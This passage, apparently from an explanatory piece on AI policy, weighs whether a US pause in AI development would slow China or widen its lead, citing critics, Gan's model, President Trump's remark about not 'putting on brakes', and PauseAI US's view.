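- The other country could end up so far ahead that it has more time for safety than either country had before.
- It could feel less pressure to hurry and slow down too.
- It could slow down because it had been copying the leader's models and no longer had anything new to copy.

Critics consider the first two outcomes unlikely. They accept that followers would have less to copy, but expect the gap to close anyway. The gap also closes in Gan's model, even though the model assumes that followers borrow heavily. The critics add that much of the delay would come early, when they think delay is worth less.

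Supporters of a pause sometimes argue that Chinese leaders might welcome an American pause and feel less need to rush, as most Americans probably would if China credibly stopped. President Trump's comments in September are some evidence against this. He had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there, according to Condon. A leader who thinks this way might treat a rival's pause as a chance to extend the lead.

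The two sides also disagree about when the danger begins. Someone who expects the greatest risk in several years has a reason to save the lead until then. The director of PauseAI US believes the world is already in too much danger, and countries should pause first and work out the technical details later.
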